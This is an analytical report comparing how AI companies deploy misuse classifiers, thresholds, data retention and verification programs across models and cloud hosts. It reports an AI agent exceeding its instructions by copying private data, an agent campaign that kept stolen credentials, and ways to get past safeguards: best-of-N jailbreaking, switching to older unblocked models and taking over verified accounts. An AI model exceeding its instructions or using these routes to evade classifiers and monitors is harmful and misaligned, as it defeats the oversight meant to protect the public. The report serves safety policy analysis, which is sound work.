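OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes real-time blocking of misuse in two areas: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. A fast classifier first checks whether each conversation touches on either area. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety, compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The card describes the model released in September 2026, and the hazards covered may have changed with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

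OpenAI divides biological danger much as Anthropic does. Its "High" level concerns a novice trying to produce a known pathogen, and its "Critical" level concerns an expert trying to produce a new one. OpenAI has safeguards for the High level and is preparing others for Critical, a level it judges Astra has not reached. Its evidence includes another test with Dyno's virus shells, in which a perfect ranking of the candidates would score 1. Astra scored 0.528, below the 0.6 that OpenAI had set as a rough sign of Critical capability. A simple method using a freely available protein model scored 0.288.

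Astra's biology blocks extend to dual-use laboratory work. OpenAI's examples are troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. Like Anthropic, OpenAI offers looser settings to approved life-science organisations. The company worries less about one dangerous answer getting past the blocks than about a persistent user who gets help at many steps.

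In cybersecurity, OpenAI restricts large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and the building of exploits that combine several flaws, unless the user has trusted access. Its tests give a rough idea of how much the standard safeguards block. With those safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw can be attacked). With the trusted-access setting, Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. On simulated attacks of the kind security teams carry out with permission, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

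Anthropic and OpenAI are both stricter about exploits than about finding flaws, but they describe their limits on finding flaws differently. Anthropic's rule depends on whether the user supplies source code or a compiled program, while OpenAI's examples distinguish searches by scale. Anthropic's rule clearly blocks a request to find one flaw in one compiled program, but OpenAI's examples do not show whether OpenAI would block it.

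OpenAI also monitors Astra for actions that exceed its instructions, such as copying private data without permission, a hazard that involves no malicious user. While the model works as an agent, using software tools, a separate system checks its reasoning and actions for signs of this and can pause or end the conversation. Because the system runs while Astra works, a harmful action may happen before the system intervenes.

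For other harms, OpenAI relies more on how it trains its models. It tests Astra's responses to requests involving violence, self-harm and fraud. Extra protections limit what users under 18 can see.

### Why cyber classifiers came later

This is partly because AI became good at hacking later than it became worrying in biology. In April 2026, almost a year after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic first restricted a model mainly because of its hacking ability, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders and makers of critical software. OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in cybersecurity in February 2026 and has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since.

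The companies' worst cases also differ between biology and cybersecurity. A biological weapon could kill huge numbers of people, and Anthropic's 2025 policy prioritized such weapons over other misuse. A typical cyberattack does much less harm, although OpenAI's worst cases include a program that spreads by itself through widely used software and a break-in at financial institutions that costs billions of dollars.

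Estimates of the cyber danger still differ. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. In one test, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a widely used web browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Anthropic places the model behind Fable 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers, which covers models that help with known techniques but still need people to complete large operations. The upper tier requires fully autonomous operations and new offensive methods, and Anthropic had not yet seen such methods.

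The two ratings may reflect a real difference between the models, or only different tests and definitions. Both companies put blocking classifiers on their models despite the different ratings. Anthropic did so because its model's test results were strong, without waiting for it to reach the upper tier.

Even a company that took the danger seriously had reasons to hesitate before applying classifiers to security work, which is dual use, like biology. A classifier usually cannot detect whether a system's owner has agreed to a test. Wrongly blocking a defender's request can also directly help attackers, because the flaw the defender was trying to find remains unfixed.

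Wrongly interrupting legitimate work does more harm in subjects with more legitimate users. Suppose a service handles a million programming sessions and 10,000 virology sessions a day. A classifier that wrongly interrupts 1% of each would interrupt 10,000 programming sessions and 100 virology sessions. Nearly all programming has some connection with security, so a company that started by blocking the whole subject of security, as Anthropic did with biology, would make its model useless to many customers.

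### Coverage by company

The table below counts fallback to a weaker model as blocking. "Not stated" means Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 or its product page for Fable 5.2 does not name a safeguard for that hazard. "Outside the two areas" means OpenAI's real-time misuse blocking does not cover the hazard. The rows for Google, xAI and Meta are marked "not checked", so their models may or may not have classifiers.

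| Company and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Distillation | Frontier AI development | Fraud and scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 (June 2026) | Blocking classifier | Not stated | Blocking classifier | Blocking classifier | Blocking classifier, described in the system card | Outside the cyber classifiers; a separate classifier may apply |
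| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Blocking classifier | Not stated | Blocking classifier | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Blocking classifier | Outside the two areas | Blocking classifier | Outside the two areas | Outside the two areas | Trained refusal; outside the two areas |
| Google, Gemini 4 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
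| xAI, Grok 4.7 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta, Muse Wonder | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

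## Which models get which safeguards

A company that has built a classifier for biological weapons or cyberattacks still has to choose which of its models to run it on. Most developers test how much a model could help someone do serious harm, and add stronger safeguards if the result reaches a threshold they set in advance.

### Setting a threshold

Suppose a company decides that a model needs classifiers once it can guide a beginner through an attack that normally requires an expert. Before release, the company might ask beginners to break into a practice network, giving half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. If both groups did equally badly, the company would release the model with its ordinary safeguards.

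Capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, have become the most common kind of threshold. They are a compromise between two alternatives. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The probability and size of the harm a model could cause would be a better guide, but nobody can estimate them reliably.

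The Forum compared the cyber thresholds that six member companies had in January 2026. Most of these thresholds reflect concern that a model could help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that it could carry out a whole attack by itself.

| Company | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person, beyond what public tools offer, to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
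| Anthropic | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company network by itself, exploit critical flaws before defenders can fix them, or cause widespread economic damage through scams |
| Microsoft ("High" level) | Give someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
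| OpenAI ("High" level) | Remove obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |

A small model could reach one company's threshold and not another's. A small model that could run thousands of convincing scams at once might reach Meta's threshold even if it couldn't break into computer systems. Amazon counts only the help a model gives beyond what public tools offer, so a model no better than a free one would not reach its threshold, however dangerous both were.

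The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" also leave a lot of room for judgment. It advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence, because a single test is rarely enough to determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

### How biology filters reached the smallest models

Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together in May 2025. Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections, including the weapons classifiers, while the less capable Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. That September, Anthropic also gave Sonnet 4.5 ASL-3 protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them, according to the model summary in its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

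Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 in October 2025. The model had performed much like Sonnet 4 on automated "rule-out" tests, which check that a model falls clearly short of a threshold. Under ASL-2 it did not need the weapons classifiers, so it depended more heavily on its trained refusals. Those refusals were slightly less strict than those of its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, in one respect. When asked how to make the smallpox virus from scratch, Haiku 4.5 gave warnings and then a theoretical outline, whereas Haiku 3.5 had refused. Anthropic judged the outline far too vague to be harmful but said it was working on the problem.

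In 2026 Anthropic changed its scaling policy and began judging models against two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. It has treated every model released since then as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says it is hard to be fully confident that any model does.

The results for Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, show why. Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.45 on virology questions that included images, while experts averaged 0.22. On one of two longer virology tasks it scored 0.79, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. When asked to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order, it succeeded for five of ten pathogens, while Anthropic's lowest level of concern required all ten. Anthropic added classifiers even though a company that wanted to avoid them could have pointed to the two results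 that fell short.

Haiku 5.5 came out in October 2026 with the same chemical and biological filters as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. On four automated tests related to known weapons, it roughly matched or exceeded Sonnet 5 but scored below Opus 5. Within a year, Anthropic's smallest tier had gone from not needing these filters to having them.

Anthropic assessed Haiku 5.5's weapons capabilities with automated tests only, without the expert reviews and trials with human participants that it uses for its most capable models. This made little difference for CB-1, because Anthropic assumed the model had reached that threshold. The lighter testing matters more for the decision not to give Haiku 5.5 the broader protections used on Opus 5.5.

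### Two levels of biology protection

Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same expanded biology safeguards, which also restrict dual-use research. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the narrower filters.

| Model | Ability relevant to known weapons | Ability relevant to new weapons | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | About the same as Sonnet 5 or higher; below Opus 5 | Above Sonnet 5; below Opus 5 | Narrower |
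| Sonnet 5.5 | Close to Opus 5.5 | Similar to or below Opus 5; well below Opus 5.5 | Narrower |
| Opus 5.5 | Similar to earlier models treated as CB-1 | Similar to Mythos 5.1 | Broader |

Only one of the three models has the broader filters, even though Anthropic treats all three as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The difference seems to come from how close Anthropic thinks each model is to CB-2. Sonnet 5.5, for example, struggled with long, open-ended research tasks.

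Deciding which safeguards a model gets takes a good deal of judgment beyond automated test scores. Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests related to new weapons, and slightly better on some. Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this area. It gave Opus 5 the same protections as Opus 4.8, while Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, had broader protections.

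Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 would not have reached CB-2 because several stronger models had not. This reasoning avoids repeating expensive trials for every small model, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at a particular skill. Haiku 5.5 outperformed both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, so Anthropic's conclusion still seems reasonable. The comparison would be less reliable if a small model did unusually well at a skill that an attacker particularly needed.

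### Cyber blocking from Opus 4.7 onwards

Anthropic's cyber safeguards have depended less on formal thresholds. The company said in its November 2025 summary of Opus 4.5 that its scaling policy set no such thresholds for cyber capabilities. The policy also did not require Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic began automatically blocking cyber requests that month with Opus 4.7. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Anthropic wanted to try the new safeguards on a less capable model before releasing models like Mythos more widely. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 also had cyber blocking.

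Anthropic says it scales these safeguards to each model's capabilities and to how much more the model could help an attacker than other widely used models and tools could. Sonnet 5 blocks prohibited and high-risk requests but allows searches for vulnerabilities, much like Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's tests show large differences between the tiers. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack. With safeguards off and encouragement to keep trying, the models did as follows:

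| Model | Average points out of 16 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.07 | 0 |

These results support giving Fable 5 stricter cyber safeguards than Sonnet 5. Safeguards match capability less closely for vulnerability searches. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, yet Fable 5.1, which shares Mythos 5.1's underlying model, allows users to search source code for vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 does. Otherwise, Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky dual-use requests as Fable 5's.

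Haiku models appear to have no comparable blocking. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from July 2026, covers only those two classes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how security professionals can get some blocks lifted, and as of October it covered Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Haiku. The omission probably means that Haiku has no such blocks, though it could have some that nobody can get lifted.

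If so, Haiku 5.5 has Opus 5's biology filters without its cyber blocks. Anthropic's two standards could explain this. CB-1 depends on what the model itself can do, so small models reach it as they improve. The cyber standard also depends on what other models can do. If the best available models improve just as quickly, a small model may never add much to what attackers already have.

### The gap on Opus 4.6

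Anthropic has described the cyber safeguards on Opus 4.6 in two ways that are hard to reconcile. When it released the model in February 2026, it announced new probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal signals) to detect misuse faster. It also said it would respond to misuse in more ways, including by blocking traffic it detected as malicious. But in June it said Opus 4.6 "does not have blocking cyber safeguards".

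Both statements could be true if Anthropic monitored Opus 4.6 and intervened in particular cases of misuse, but did not automatically block every request in a forbidden category. A ransomware author might then get some answers before Anthropic acted, if the model itself did not refuse.

Opus 4.6 probably did not gain automatic blocking later. If it had, security professionals using it would have needed exemptions, but until October 2026 the verification program covered only Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The same reasoning suggests that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 never gained blocking either. However, the July help page refers to safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models without excluding older ones, which could mean that Opus 4.6 had gained it.

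Opus 4.6 is good enough at cybersecurity for this to matter. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws from a short description, it succeeded 67% of the time. Sonnet 5, which does have cyber blocks, succeeded 53% of the time with its safeguards off. Opus 4.6 also found the Firefox crashes that Anthropic later used to test whether other models could build attacks.

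The gap is smaller than those results suggest, because Sonnet 5's safeguards also allow people to look for flaws. The missing blocks matter more for requests to write malicious software, build exploits or steal data. Even for those requests, the early blocks were far from complete. Anthropic's automated attacker finished most of its test tasks on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 with their default safeguards on.

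People with harmless projects also had a reason to prefer the older model. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported being blocked while working on an assembly-line scheduling program. Cursor replied that Opus 4.7 had stricter cyber safeguards than Opus 4.6 and suggested switching to Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.

### Older models still on sale

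A company can close a gap in an old model by adding the missing safeguard or by withdrawing the model. Anthropic has withdrawn several old models. The table combines Anthropic's safety summaries with the retirement dates in its *Model deprecations* and on its page for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Weapons classifiers | Automatic cyber blocking | Availability in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Not required (ASL-2) | None at release | Retired in June 2026 |
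| Opus 4 | Yes (ASL-3) | None at release | Retired |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Yes (ASL-3) | None at release | Retired on November 30, 2026 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Not required (ASL-2) | Probably none | On sale |
| Opus 4.5 | Yes (ASL-3) | Probably none | Retirement announced on November 23, 2026 |
| Opus 4.6 | Yes (ASL-3) | None as of June 2026 | On sale until at least February 5, 2027 |

Haiku 4.5 is the clearest remaining gap in biology. Anthropic had promised to keep it available only until October 15, 2026, but still listed it as active in late November. Customers could choose between a 2025 Haiku model that did not need weapons classifiers for release and a 2026 one that had them. An attacker would gain little from the older model if free models could help just as much, and Anthropic judged from its tests at release that the model was well below the level that worried the company.

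The main gap in safeguards for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic now labels "legacy", is in cybersecurity. An attacker who switched to it from Opus 4.7 to avoid cyber blocking would still face its classifiers against weapons.

Other companies that offer Anthropic's models can withdraw them earlier. GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 from its programming assistant, Copilot, on September 1, 2026. All the replacements it suggested for Opus 4.6 had cyber blocking. As an exception, GitHub kept Sonnet 4.6 for individual subscribers on annual plans.

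### Smaller models from other companies

OpenAI uses activation classifiers on only two of its three GPT-5.6 models. It also uses classifiers that read the text of a conversation, so the third model may still be protected.

The cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google and Meta depend on what a model can do or the damage it could cause, not its size or price. A cheap model that reached one of them should therefore get stronger safeguards. It is unclear from the thresholds alone whether this has happened. Google's Flash models, Meta's low-cost Muse Ember and xAI's cheaper Grok models may or may not have classifiers. xAI's threshold for cyber safeguards is also unclear, because the Forum's comparison did not include the company.

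### Where the rule can fail

Thresholds usually concern how much a model helps one person or group, so, like the draft CJS scale for jailbreaks, they can underestimate small gains spread across thousands of beginners. This matters most for cheap models, which many people can afford to use heavily. The Forum says there is still no settled way to count such help. Meta's threshold for scams is an exception because it is based on total economic damage.

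A model's abilities can also turn out to be greater than they seemed at release, as users find better instructions and tools. Anthropic saw something similar in its second round of testing Sonnet 5 on the RNA task, when it gave the model eight scored reports of earlier attempts by the more capable Mythos Preview and up to 24 hours of computer use instead of two. Sonnet 5 improved on every measure and did about as well overall as Opus 4.8 under the same conditions. Better instructions helped less on ExploitBench, where telling Sonnet 5 to keep going when it stopped early raised its average only from 3.96 to 4.18 points, and it still built no complete attack.

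Anthropic responds by testing models from the start under conditions that favor high scores. For its automated tests on weapons, it ran several versions of Sonnet 5, including one not trained to refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score on each test. This guards against mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability, but methods invented later could still reveal abilities the tests missed. The Forum adds that developers have no standard way to equip models for these tests, which makes results hard to compare across developers.

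Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its current models, so it can reconsider older models as well as new ones. Reassessing a model such as Haiku 4.5 would reduce the danger only if Anthropic then added classifiers or withdrew the model.

Adding safeguards to an old model takes work. Anthropic's cyber classifiers are probes, which the Forum notes usually need retraining for each version of a model. This is a weaker excuse for Opus 4.6, which already had probes to detect misuse. Anthropic's general policy suggests another reason for leaving Opus 4.6 alone, which is that as better models became available, it offered attackers fewer capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

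That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision to give Sonnet 5 cyber blocks. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym and came out almost five months later, when attackers had more alternatives. CyberGym is only one test, and Sonnet 5 may be better at other parts of an attack. But the timing of the releases probably mattered as much as the models' abilities, because Anthropic introduced automatic blocking after it had released Opus 4.6.

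## How safeguards differ between products, endpoints and cloud hosts

Customers can reach the same model in several ways. Fable 5.2, for example, is available in Anthropic's apps, through its API, and through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These routes may differ in whether classifiers block dangerous requests in real time, whether anyone stores the traffic and reviews it later, and whether a customer can get permission to use looser safeguards.

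Suppose an employee at each of three companies asks the same model for a working exploit. The first company lets the model's developer store its conversations for 30 days, the second has an agreement that nobody stores them, and the third is a security firm with trusted access. The classifier blocks the request at the first two companies and allows it at the third. An investigator can also review what else the employee at the first company asked that month, but may have no records to review at the second.

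### Blocking on partner clouds

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. Its documentation for Fable 5 on Bedrock describes classifiers that block dual-use requests in cybersecurity and biology. AWS does not charge for a prompt that the classifiers block before the model starts answering, but if they block an answer partway through, it charges for the text already written. These billing rules imply that the classifiers check both prompts and answers.

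When a classifier blocks a request, most Claude applications automatically pass it to an Opus model. On Bedrock, the customer's software instead receives a refusal that names the restricted category, and the customer decides what to do next.

Anthropic also runs its real-time classifiers for customers whose conversations are not stored. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the classifiers apply to all traffic, and an exemption affects only the storage and review of past conversations. AWS announced in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Fable 5 had stronger protections against misuse when it returned to Bedrock after its suspension in June 2026.

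These are companies' descriptions, not attack tests. A host could still connect a classifier incorrectly, as Anthropic did in its 2025 tests. But the documents contain no evidence that Anthropic blocks less on partner clouds.

### What stored traffic reveals

Some attacks are hard to recognise from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation independently had a 1% chance of getting past a classifier, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Someone reading a log of the traffic would see hundreds of nearly identical failures before the success, but a classifier that judges each request separately would miss that pattern.

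Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists this attack among its reasons for storing traffic, along with espionage and extortion campaigns. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a real operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next.

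Under zero data retention, a provider stores no prompts or answers after replying, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged conversations for up to two years even then. The missing records are therefore mostly of requests that no classifier flagged. These may include successful jailbreaks, which the company most needs to see to repair the classifier.

### The 30-day rule

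On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models with similar or greater capabilities. The rule applies wherever these models are offered, including partner clouds. If a business without storage calls Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, the request fails. The business can turn storage on for one workspace (a separate area within its account) and keep zero retention everywhere else.

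By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety flag or a legal duty requires it to keep some. It has promised not to train models on this data. Nothing changed for people using ordinary Claude subscriptions, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

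By November the 30-day retention rule covered versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. It did not cover Opus 5.5, even though Anthropic had called that model its "most capable cyber model yet" in October. A customer with zero retention can therefore use Opus 5.5 without leaving the 30 days of records that Fable requires, but would still face real-time blocks.

AWS's *Data retention* explains that each Bedrock customer chooses how much storage and review to allow, and each model has a minimum. A customer who allows no storage cannot use Fable without an exemption. A customer who allows storage and human review can use both Fable and Opus 4.8, but AWS stores only the Fable traffic, because Opus 4.8 does not require storage.

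Someone who tried to build malicious software with Opus 4.8 might therefore face the same classifiers on Bedrock as on an ordinary Claude subscription, but leave investigators far less to examine.

### Who can examine the records

The company that handles the data also differs by service. Anthropic handles it on its own API, on Claude Platform on AWS, on Microsoft Foundry (Microsoft's service for running AI models), and on a version of Google's cloud service that Anthropic manages. AWS handles it on Bedrock, and Google handles it on the version of its cloud service that Google manages.

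InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers using Fable 5 at first had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which could have people review them. Data from earlier Claude models had stayed with AWS. Fable 5 data now stays with AWS too, which keeps it for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review what the classifiers flag. The old sharing setting still exists, but choosing it no longer sends anything to Anthropic.

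The newer arrangement gives customers more privacy, but it may make some attacks harder to piece together. Suppose an attacker uses Anthropic's API to plan a break-in and Bedrock to write the software for it. Anthropic would hold the planning conversations and AWS the coding ones, so neither could see the whole attack in its own records. They might still warn each other about a suspicious customer.

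For OpenAI's models, AWS stores less. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out different rules for the two developers:

| Models on Bedrock | Traffic AWS stores for up to 30 days | Later checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models | Only what a classifier flags | Automated |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 | Everything | Automated, with possible human review of flagged traffic |

If an attacker split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and no classifier flagged any of them, AWS would have a record of the questions if they were sent to Fable, but not if they were sent to an OpenAI model. Eligible customers can also ask AWS to store nothing from OpenAI's models. These differences in storage do not show that OpenAI's real-time blocking is weaker.

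### Letting customers hold the data

Many businesses, particularly in regulated industries, struggled to use a model that required their data to be stored. A law firm, for instance, may have to keep outsiders from reading its clients' documents. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, on an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced on September 1, 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until the alternative was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. AWS set December 31, 2026 as the end of that exemption on Bedrock.

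Under the new system, the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Automated monitoring scans a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen passwords. If it finds something, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. The customer's security team reviews the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*).

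The system entered public beta on November 23. It works on Anthropic's API, both AWS services and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry is due soon. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring.

A bank's own security team may judge some flags better than Anthropic could. If an employee asks for help breaking into a payment server, the team can find out whether the bank authorised this as a security test, while Anthropic would see only the request. The team also has a strong reason to act if someone has stolen an employee's password.

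The arrangement is much weaker if the customer is the attacker, because a company set up to carry out cyberattacks would receive the warnings about its own behaviour. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the system to eligible organisations and keeping the real-time classifiers on, so the remaining protection depends heavily on how well it chooses those organisations.

The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, because Anthropic still required 30 days of storage by default for Fable 5.2 in November. CX Today also reports that OpenAI announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August. It monitors for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

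### One model under two names

The third difference between surfaces is permission to use looser safeguards. At Anthropic, this permission often comes with the name Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, as with version 5.

With Mythos 5, Anthropic planned to lift the cyber safeguards for one group of customers and the biology and chemistry safeguards for another. A cyber defender who used the model to look for flaws in a hospital's software would not automatically get help modifying a virus. AWS (2026) therefore oversimplified when it described Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 "without those safety classifiers".

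### The Cyber Verification Program

Security professionals can apply for looser cyber safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
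| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations only | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfer networks | Organisations only | 25 |

A volunteer who maintains open-source software could apply for Defense Access, which requires a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access also needs evidence of its work, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation that applies for Specialized Access. Defense Access covers most of what power companies need, so running one is not enough to qualify for Specialized Access.

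Anthropic also considers where an organisation operates and whom it serves. It is more cautious with applicants that work mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or use them for something else. It may also turn down applicants that a government could force to hand over their access.

In all three tiers, Anthropic still prohibits denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion and election interference. The program does not change the biology safeguards. Approved users may still have permitted work blocked by mistake.

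A verified account would be valuable to an attacker, so members must protect theirs. Red Team Access requires background checks, organisation-controlled devices, and logins that resist phishing (tricking someone into giving away a password). Defense Access has lighter rules, but from December 15, 2026 it also requires phishing-resistant logins and bans long-lived API keys, the passwords software uses to call a model.

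Who gets looser safeguards after an approval depends on the product. A business on an Enterprise plan can limit them to employees in a particular role, but on a smaller Team plan they apply to everyone. If a ten-person company on a Team plan were approved so that its one security engineer could study malware, an attacker could get the same access by taking over any of the other nine accounts.

### How access changed after July

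The program was much simpler in July 2026. It had one level of access, and Anthropic did not offer it on Bedrock or on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models. Availability has since widened considerably:

| Surface | July 2026 | Current program |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API | One level | Defense Access on individual and Team plans; all tiers on Enterprise plans and the API |
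| Microsoft Foundry | One level | All tiers |
| Google Cloud | Not available | All tiers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not available | All tiers, but only for customers with a zero-retention exemption or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| Other companies' apps | Some apps | Defense and Red Team Access on participating apps |

Google Cloud customers who use Google's managed service must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model. This lets Anthropic examine suspicious traffic there, which may explain why Google Cloud opened to the program before Bedrock did.

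The July list of surfaces where professionals could get some blocks lifted is now wrong about Google Cloud and incomplete about Bedrock. Even in July, it did not show that any surface had weaker blocking.

### Why Bedrock offers less access

Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags for most program members, and says the Bedrock restriction exists because Bedrock does not yet support such review. A penetration tester on Bedrock may therefore face blocks that a colleague on Microsoft Foundry can get lifted. Bedrock is stricter for most customers, and the difference does not help attackers.

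Anthropic's explanation is hard to reconcile with AWS's documentation, which allows AWS staff to review flagged Fable traffic. Neither company explains the difference. Anthropic may mean review by its own staff, which AWS does not allow. The two companies may also be describing different models, since AWS lists only Fable models as requiring human review, while the verification program also covers Opus and Sonnet.

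On Bedrock, customers exempt from having their conversations stored can join the program, but other customers can't, even if they are willing to have theirs stored. The reason seems to be that Anthropic has already agreed to do without human review for the exempt customers.

Exempt customers on other surfaces can also use the program for their own internal work without storage. This probably leaves the least protection of the arrangements described here, because an attacker who took over such an account would face fewer blocks and leave fewer records. Anthropic relies on vetting and account security to prevent that.

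The restriction may ease soon. Anthropic has said Bedrock customers using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can apply to the program, and the public beta now includes Bedrock.

### Looser safeguards for biologists

Biologists have fewer ways to get blocks lifted. In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls the resulting scheme the Life Sciences Verification Program and describes it as invite-only. Anthropic also said projects in a separate grant scheme for rare disease research might be eligible for exemptions if they were likely to trigger its biology classifiers.

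An independent malware researcher can apply for Defense Access, while an independent virologist may have to wait for an invitation. This difference fits the companies' worst-case scenarios, since wrongly approving a biologist could contribute to a pandemic.

OpenAI also offers a less restricted version of its services for biology, but only to selected institutions with service agreements, through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It reviews each applicant's governance, biosafety and security before granting access, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can hinder useful research. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's trusted-access setting, Daybreak Blue, changes what Astra will do far more than the choice of cloud host seems to, judging by the companies' documents.

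### Filters that customers control

Cloud companies also sell filters that work alongside the developer's classifiers. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on Bedrock can turn on Amazon's Guardrails to block abusive messages or made-up answers. The bank chooses the Guardrails settings, but it can't adjust Anthropic's classifiers itself and needs Anthropic's permission to loosen them.

Guardrails can protect a bank from people who misuse its chatbot, but they do little to stop a malicious AWS customer, who can leave them off. A host with many optional filters is therefore not necessarily better protected against a determined attacker.

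AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) reports that the filters can block "up to 88%" of harmful content. That figure covers harmful text and images generally, so it cannot be compared with results for classifiers aimed at weapons or cyberattacks. Since April 2026, a company's administrators have been able to enforce the same filters across all its AWS accounts, so the filters apply even if a team forgets to turn them on.

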